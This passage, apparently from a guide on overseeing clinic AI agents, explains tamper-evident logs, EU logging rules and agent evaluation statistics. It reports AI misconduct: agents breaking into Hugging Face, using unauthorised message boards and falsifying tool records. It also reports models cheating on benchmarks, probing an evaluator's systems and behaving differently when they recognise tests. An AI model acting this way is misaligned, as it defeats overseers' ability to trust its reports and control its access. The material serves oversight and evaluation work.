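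Some of the trouble comes from undefined words in the formula. "Approved" might mean that a manager read the request, or that a tired receptionist clicked "allow" for the sixtieth time that day. NIST warns that agents which ask too often train people to approve without thinking, much as people give in to attackers who send repeated login prompts. "Pay" might not cover a credit towards the next visit, which costs the clinics about as much as a refund. Nguyen and Husain found this kind of gap in their simulation. Their rule against processing a transaction twice relied on the transaction's ID, which some models left out. This is partly why the rule stopped only 75% of those attacks.

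AI systems can now write many machine-checked proofs that once took specialists months, so a small vendor could afford to re-verify its gate after every change. A proof checker compares the code with the written rule, though, and can't check whether that rule matches what the clinics meant. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say of their own proofs that if someone encodes the policy wrongly, a valid proof can support a decision the organisation never wanted.

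AI can also help write the rule, but someone at the clinics has to judge the result. The models in the review by Dantas and colleagues usually mistranslated plain-language rules. Newer models may do much better, but even a perfect translation of "no refund above $200 without approval" would have allowed the two $150 refunds.

Verification that takes little effort is probably most useful here for finding such cases before a patient does. The vendor could have a program search for the largest sum the clinics could pay out in a day without anyone's approval, then show the manager the sequence of refunds that produces it. A manager who can't read the formula can still decide whether the clinics meant to allow two refunds of $150.

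## Records of what an agent did

The payment system shows that Ruth received $150 refunds at two o'clock and three o'clock, but not why the agent paid her twice. To find out, the clinics' manager needs a record of what the agent received, what it did and who had allowed it to do so.

### What to record

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct one action. For the second refund, it might look like this:

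| Field | Entry | What it helps the manager find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The assistant's request and the earlier conversation | Whether the assistant asked twice or the agent repeated itself |
| Versions | Model X, April release; instructions version 14; settings | Whether a recent change caused the mistake |
| Tool call | Refund $150 to patient 4471 | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Paid, reference 88213 | Whether it worked |
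| Approval | None required below $200 | Which rule or person allowed it |
| Time | May 12, 3:00:17 p.m., entry 5,118 | Whether the first refund had already gone through |

The entry should include the settings because an agent can get worse while its model stays the same, as happened with Claude Code in 2026. The entry should also identify the particular agent, which is impossible if several agents share one API key. Otsuka and colleagues report that such sharing is common.

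Sokolov calls a signed record of this kind an action evidence package. It contains an identifier for the action, the person or rule that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. *Verifiability-First Agents*, an anonymous workshop submission, proposes something smaller, a signed receipt for each tool call:

receipt = (identifier, tool, hash of the arguments, hash of the result, time, signature)

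A program that sits between the agent and its tools writes the receipts. They are compact and reveal little, because they contain hashes instead of the data. But the manager couldn't reconstruct the refund from a receipt unless somebody had also kept the original data. The receipt also leaves out the versions and the approval.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature on each entry doesn't stop the vendor from rewriting the log, because the vendor holds the signing key and can sign the new version too. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. Each new hash covers the one before it:

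hₖ = hash(hₖ₋₁, hash(entryₖ))

If the vendor changes entry 5,118 from $150 to $50, *h*₅₁₁₈ changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who kept a later hash can recompute the chain and see that the hash no longer matches.

Checking a single entry this way takes a lot of data. In a log of one million entries, someone who has only the last hash and wants to check the first entry needs the hashes of all the others, which total about 32 megabytes.

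A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The logging program hashes every entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs together, then pairs of those results, until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries whose hashes are A to H,

root = hash(hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D)), hash(hash(E, F), hash(G, H)))

To show that the third entry is in the log, the vendor sends the manager the entry and three hashes: D, hash(A, B), and the combined hash of E to H. The manager hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D, combines the result with hash(A, B), and combines that with the hash of E to H. If the final hash matches the root the manager already holds, the entry is in the log.

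Three hashes are enough because each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered, and 2³ = 8. For a million entries,

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need only 30 hashes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

### Copies outside the operator's control

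Neither structure helps if only the vendor holds the hashes. The vendor could change one entry, recompute a million hashes in seconds, and present a consistent log. Someone outside the vendor therefore has to receive the root before any dispute arises.

The vendor could send the clinics the root every hour. It could also ask an independent service to check that each new log extends the old one and then countersign the root. Or it could publish the roots, since a 32-byte root reveals nothing useful about any patient.

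The vendor could still change entries from the current hour, before the next root goes out. It could also keep two logs and send the root of one to the clinics and the root of the other to an insurer. Each log would pass every check when examined alone. The clinics and the insurer would discover this only by comparing roots, which is easy if the vendor has to publish them all in one place.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

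A log has integrity if nobody has altered it after its entries were written. It is complete if it leaves nothing out, and accurate if each entry was correct when the software wrote it. Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only integrity. If the vendor's software never logged a refund, or logged the wrong amount, every hash would still match.

Numbering the entries shows whether someone later removed one, but it doesn't reveal actions that the software never logged. The design in *Verifiability-First Agents* goes further by rejecting any tool call that bypasses the program that writes the receipts. For this to work at the clinics, only that program must have the password to the payment system. If the agent can also get the password, it can pay refunds without leaving a receipt.

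It is harder to establish that the entries are true, because the software that writes them may be faulty or may deliberately write false entries. Sokolov proposes tying each entry to a hardware-signed report and giving a two-part verdict. The verdict on permission is authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete, indeterminate. The verdict on the machine is attested, contested or expired. An action that is authorised but contested deserves the most attention, because the log shows no violation even though the chip's measurements don't match the system the operator claims to run. Neither part would show the manager whether Ruth received $150 or $50.

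The payment provider keeps its own list of refunds, which the clinics can download and match with the agent's log by reference number. If a refund appears only in the provider's list, either the log left it out or an employee paid it by hand. A refund that appears only in the agent's log either failed or never happened. If the amounts differ, at least one record is wrong, and the provider has less reason than the vendor to falsify its own.

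The clinics should get the list directly from the provider, since a copy from the vendor would add little. Their own calendar can also confirm bookings. But some actions leave no trace in any other system. If the agent told a patient that her chest pain could wait until Thursday, the only independent record may be on her phone.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Investigators also used such records in a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

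METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and one Redwood employee, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later.

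The evidence came from two sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which added up to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

METR could use the two sets to test whether the transcripts were complete. By the second visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, it could find the writers of only three, and a closer search by OpenAI found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the transcripts. After METR wrote this in its draft, OpenAI provided every transcript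 from the test that mentioned the board's address. There were 1,196, some of which METR already had.

METR repeated the check on 100 new messages, using about 1,300 transcripts in all. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the probable author of six more. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts stopped early, and resets of the agents' machines had wiped parts of others.

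The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimate for a step *i* between them was

tᵢ = tₐ + (t_b − tₐ) × (i − a) / (b − a)

METR had to estimate when some entries were made because not every entry recorded a time. To test the method, it hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors were probably larger where they were sparse.

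Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It went through every transcript 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deleting messages or deceiving people, and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents followed up on the results and wrote summaries, which the investigators spot-checked.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR concluded that about 1,200 of them had communicated on the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six cases, and none did so.

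In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool records. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have detected this, because the entry was already false when the system recorded it. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It also looked for subtler ones, but could not rule them out. METR learned of the successful falsification only on its third visit, and even then it missed a case by the agent that had started the board.

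METR also could not rule out that agents had changed the message board. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR thought tampering unlikely because the attempts it saw to delete messages had failed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked. METR also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

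Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader is a more awkward problem, because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave malicious code a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

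OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data.

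METR's account of what OpenAI's agents did from July 7 to 13 is fairly strong evidence, because METR tested the records it received, found that most of the relevant activity was missing, and got a much better set. But OpenAI chose the dates, and its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so METR's report can't show how unusual that week was.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

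METR had argued in July that investigations of serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The main evidence of motive is the reasoning that models write before they act. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 agents as interested in the program that would score their test, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. When the system had to choose a main one, it chose the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

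The agents' written reasoning is worth taking seriously, partly because much of it was incriminating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF means Hugging Face. Agents planned to falsify their tool records but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have been aware that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, or may have learned in training not to worry about a scoring program reading it. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described using written reasoning to catch models that cheated on tests despite knowing that their users wouldn't want them to.

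The agents' behaviour also fits the motive they gave. Two days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks, so stealing answers would have gained them little. They believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they wanted to know how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so their reasoning was good evidence of what they believed but not of how the test worked.

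A motive's absence from a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence. METR found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, but a model can act on something it never writes down. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful, so labeling their motive may suggest more of a plan than they had. If a company trained a model to write reasoning that looked acceptable, the reasoning would reveal much less about why the model acted.

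The reasoning is most useful to the clinics as a lead to check against other records. Suppose the agent wrote at three o'clock that Ruth's first refund had probably failed. If the log shows an error message at two o'clock, the explanation is plausible and the vendor should fix how the agent handles errors. If the log shows "paid", the agent either ignored the result or never received it. But the vendor may not have the full reasoning, because companies that sell access to closed models often provide only a summary.

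### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they each control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

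These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

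An agent that only books appointments and pays refunds is probably not high-risk. But Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, so a clinic in the EU should get legal advice before it lets an agent decide which symptoms are urgent.

The three articles don't require a hash chain or an outside copy, so a company could probably comply with a log it can rewrite. If the clinics want hourly roots and the right to see entries, they need to put both in the contract.

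### Logging and privacy

A full log of the clinics' agent would contain detailed information about thousands of patients, including their symptoms, complaints and money troubles. A thief could steal any copy, or an employee could browse it. Patients may also have a right to have their data deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a log designed to make every deletion visible.

The usual compromise is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the text elsewhere, so that the clinics can delete a conversation without breaking the chain. But someone could still work out what a deleted entry said by hashing guesses until one matches. If an entry contains only one of 10,000 patient numbers and a whole-dollar refund of up to $200, there are two million possibilities, which a laptop could try in seconds. The logging program should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing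 it, and delete that number along with the text.

Once the text of a conversation is deleted, though, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The clinics could keep refund amounts, approvals, versions and times for years but delete most conversations after six months. That works for a disputed refund but works badly for a patient who learns a year later that her chest pain was serious and wants to know what the agent told her. The clinics should therefore keep any conversation that mentions symptoms for as long as they keep other medical records.

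A Merkle tree lets the vendor show an auditor one conversation and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing any others. If the auditor needs to search for a pattern across many conversations, the clinics can let the auditor read them on the clinics' own computers and take away only the findings, much as METR did at OpenAI.

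## Tests of how an agent behaves

The log shows what the clinics' agent has already told patients, but the clinics also want to know what it will tell future ones. In an agent evaluation, testers give the agent made-up jobs and grade how it handles them. These evaluations are the main source of evidence about situations that haven't come up yet, though it is easy to conclude too much from a good result.

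### How testers build an evaluation

A tester starts with a task, such as helping a patient who wants to move an appointment and mentions halfway through that her chest feels tight. The tester also builds a simulated environment for the agent to act in. For the clinics, that means a copy of the calendar, a payment system that moves no real money and, usually, another AI model that plays the patient.

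A grader then decides whether the agent passed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how several benchmarks do this. SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software, runs automatic checks on the repaired code. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the company's database after the conversation with what it should contain. If no program can do the grading, an AI model can act as judge. A database check would catch a refund that the clinics' agent paid twice, but not a conversation in which the agent booked the right slot and told the patient not to worry about her chest, so a nurse or an AI judge also has to read the conversation.

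Testers run each task more than once because the agent may handle it differently each time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the first run. Otherwise, a vendor whose agent scores 94% can easily set the minimum at 93% afterward.

Testers give the agent ordinary tasks to see how it treats ordinary patients. They also run adversarial tests, in which they try to make it fail, for example by posing as the clinic's manager or hiding an instruction to the agent inside a patient's form.

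### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a certifier runs 5,000 test conversations and the agent makes no dangerous mistake. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

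If an agent makes no dangerous mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of such mistakes is about 3/n. For 5,000 trials the bound is 0.06%, so the agent could still make 60 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 conversations. For the vendor's 500 simulated conversations it is 0.6%, or 600 mistakes. A single failure in the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The trials are seldom independent, though. Hardly anyone writes 5,000 separate situations. A certifier is more likely to write 50 templates and generate 100 variants of each by changing the names, dates and wording. If the agent handles one patient with a tight chest correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the second conversation adds less information than the first. With *m* variants per template and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same template,

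effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 conversations provide only as much evidence as about 240 independent ones. The bound rises to about 1.25%, which allows 1,250 mistakes in 100,000 conversations. Writing more variants of each template barely helps. With 1,000 per template, the certifier could advertise 50,000 tests, but they would be equivalent to only 249 independent ones. Spreading the original 5,000 over 500 templates would be equivalent to about 1,790 and lower the bound to 0.17%. The clinics should therefore ask how many different situations the certifier wrote.

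The certifier also can't measure the correlation unless some trials fail. If none do, the certifier has to use the value from an earlier test that had failures, or guess.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents, and warns that evaluators may not make clear which one they are estimating. The clinics care about the wider range. The bound applies to that range only if the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones, and an engineer's idea of a worried patient may differ greatly from a real patient.

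No bound of this kind covers attackers, because they don't choose messages at random. Suppose one message in a million would make the agent pay a stranger. A random test of 5,000 messages has about a 0.5% chance of including such a message. An attacker tries a wording, sees how close the reply came, and adjusts the next one. After finding a message that works, the attacker can send it every time, and the failure rate for those conversations is close to 100%.

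An adversarial test that finds no failures shows that the agent withstood a certain amount of effort. If two specialists spend 40 hours trying to get money out of the agent and fail, the clinics have some evidence about how it would handle attackers with less skill or patience. For refunds, the clinics are better off with a proven limit in the payment gate, which holds for every message. They have no such gate for medical advice, so they depend on tests there.

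### Succeeding every time

If an agent completes a job 90% of the time, its chance of completing eight in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

To have a 90% chance of eight successes, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time on each.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 90% chance. Another agent might average 90% by always succeeding at nine kinds of job out of ten and always failing at the tenth. If someone picked a job at random and gave it to that agent eight times, there would be a 90% chance that it succeeded every time. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, but the clinics would much prefer the second, because they could leave the tenth kind of job to the receptionist.

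Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

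(2p̂ − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. A high score is therefore no guarantee of quality, since an agent that fails everything is perfectly consistent.

Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even as accuracy rose. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well when a tool failed, but many gave different results when someone rephrased the request. Sensitivity to wording is the greater concern for the clinics, because patients constantly rephrase things. In the customer-service tasks, agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, although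 the latest models broke far fewer rules overall.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. An average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and only 26 customer-service tasks. An AI model judged the rule violations, and the tests included no attackers. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have successors that may be more consistent. These limits don't affect the case for running each task several times.

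### Faults in the tests themselves

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Accuracy improved significantly once the faulty tasks were gone. The models also seemed better at judging their own chances, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

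Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked benchmark, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole set, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because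 neither review covered the unflagged tasks.

Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions because the checks require a detail missing from the instructions. Others accept incomplete work. Adding or subtracting a few points can't correct the published scores, because the errors go in both directions.

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting flaws in a benchmark's grading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for such flaws. Run on ten popular agent benchmarks, it found 219 flaws and reached a near-perfect score on nine of the ten without solving a single task. This shows what an agent could score by cheating, but it doesn't show that the published scores are false. The flaws can often be fixed. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and patching cut the share of exploitable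 tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

Checking a benchmark is also becoming easier. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated auditor exactly matched 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found in one benchmark, and at least partly matched 23. A certifier that sells test results could reasonably show the clinics an audit of the test too.

### Agents that cheat

Models exploit these weaknesses without being told to. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test transcripts at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the grader without doing the job. In one internal security benchmark, models crashed the target server when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in it. Successful cheating of this kind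 appeared in at least 4.8% of that benchmark's logs, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for each kind of cheating on two public benchmarks. If a test of the clinics' agent checked only whether it had marked a complaint "resolved", the agent could pass by marking every complaint resolved.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

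When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI relies on an AI monitor and people who read the transcripts, and it treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

Cheating by an agent can make a measurement useless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

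| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and METR had few long tasks already. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

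METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found some reassurance in how open the misbehaviour was. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much cheating, it would probably catch something worse. That looks too generous now, because OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack the following month, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. METR would also worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, and that part of its argument is sound.

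### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may also behave better or worse than it would with real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to near the American level within months.

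These scores depend partly on the method. Every model rated transcripts of real use as more real if a Claude model had written the replies, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they measured what a model can notice when prompted, which is probably more than it notices on its own.

Models can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them internally represent tests and real use differently. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

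It is harder to establish how much awareness of a test changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readouts of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% could reflect a great many trivial changes or a few alarming ones.

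Experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested are more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% with one added line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

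*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its true purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. For example, a model that meets a warning halfway through a task may guess that the test measures persistence and continue despite the warning.

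This may also explain peralice's result. The added line revealed that there was a test and that it was about behaviour, which gave away much of the objective. For the clinics, this means that a poor test result can mislead as well as a good one.

### Replies to evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators need to see inside the model, because a model capable of deception could behave well only when it recognises a test. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but they will miss any awareness that it doesn't write down. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found written awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time and unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time.

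To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, evaluators also have to remove it and see what changes. Apollo did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo deleted passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted such passages. Anthropic instead suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Both methods require more than black-box access to the model.

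The argument for internal access is strong, even though Apollo's own business would benefit from it. Apollo also says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box result. That is doubtful as a general rule, because Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling models about the test had no significant effect. But an outsider without internal access can't tell which results are affected, so Apollo's assumption is a sensible precaution when a mistake would have very serious consequences. Probes of a model's internal state are also limited, because they detect only what researchers have learned to look for.

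Another reply is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. They gave a model an audit transcript and a genuine one, and measured how often it picked the audit as the real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the figure from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. Perhaps awareness of being tested had little effect on cheating, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognise.

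The third reply, comparison with real use, suits the clinics best, because they have the conversations. OpenAI's researchers define the gap as

gap = success rate in the test − success rate in comparable real cases

The clinics could take 200 real conversations in which patients described symptoms to the agent, have a nurse decide what it should have done in each, and compare its record with its test score. If the agent passed urgent symptoms to a nurse in 98% of the tests but only 91% of the real cases, they should trust the 91%. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points. This comparison is possible only after the agent has dealt with real patients, who are in effect test cases. Before launch, the vendor could instead test the agent on old messages that patients sent to receptionists, with their names removed.

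### AI systems as testers

People can't write and read thousands of long conversations for every new version of an agent, so AI systems increasingly do it. Petri, for example, has one model hold varied conversations with another and flags anything worrying. Anthropic used such auditing agents for its Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, and AISI built some of its tests with an early version of Petri.

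Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It works in four stages. First, a model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next, it plays the user and the tools, adapting to the tested model's responses. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

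Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models, each altered with hidden instructions to behave in a different odd way. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the originals. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the original model promoted itself about as much.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the researchers), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. That is good agreement, but the sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

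The choice of tester also affects the result. For one of the odd behaviours, the altered and original models differed by only one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but by about six with other testers. A vendor could therefore get a cleaner report by choosing a weaker tester, without changing its agent, so a certificate should name the model that did the testing.

Shared blind spots are a more basic worry. Suppose model X tends to overlook jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack. If model X also invents the test patients, few of them will have jaw pain, and if it grades the conversations, it will pass an agent that ignores the symptom. A second tester helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each tester misses a fraction *q* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

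chance that both miss a fault = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two testers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, that rises to 5.5%. If they missed exactly the same faults, it would be 10%, and the second tester would find nothing the first had missed.

AI judges with the same blind spot would agree with each other, so agreement between judges can't establish how correlated their errors are. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), pairs of judges agreed in 86.5% to 95.1% of cases on whether an agent had seriously misbehaved. Including models' verdicts on their own runs would have changed only 6 of 318 results, which is good evidence against models favouring themselves.

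Comparisons with people are more useful. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, there were 9.4% of all tasks for which the fault engineers chose most often was that the checks were too lenient. The AI-assisted review found that fault in 4.1% of tasks.

The clinics can measure some of what the automated tester misses by asking the vendor for copies of the agent with deliberate faults. A nurse should choose the faults, because a model would plant only faults it could generate. One copy might ignore jaw pain, and another might treat a child's fever as routine. If the tester catches 14 of 20 copies, the clinics know it misses many of the mistakes a nurse would worry about, and they can have nurses write more of the test patients.

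## Inspection inside the developer

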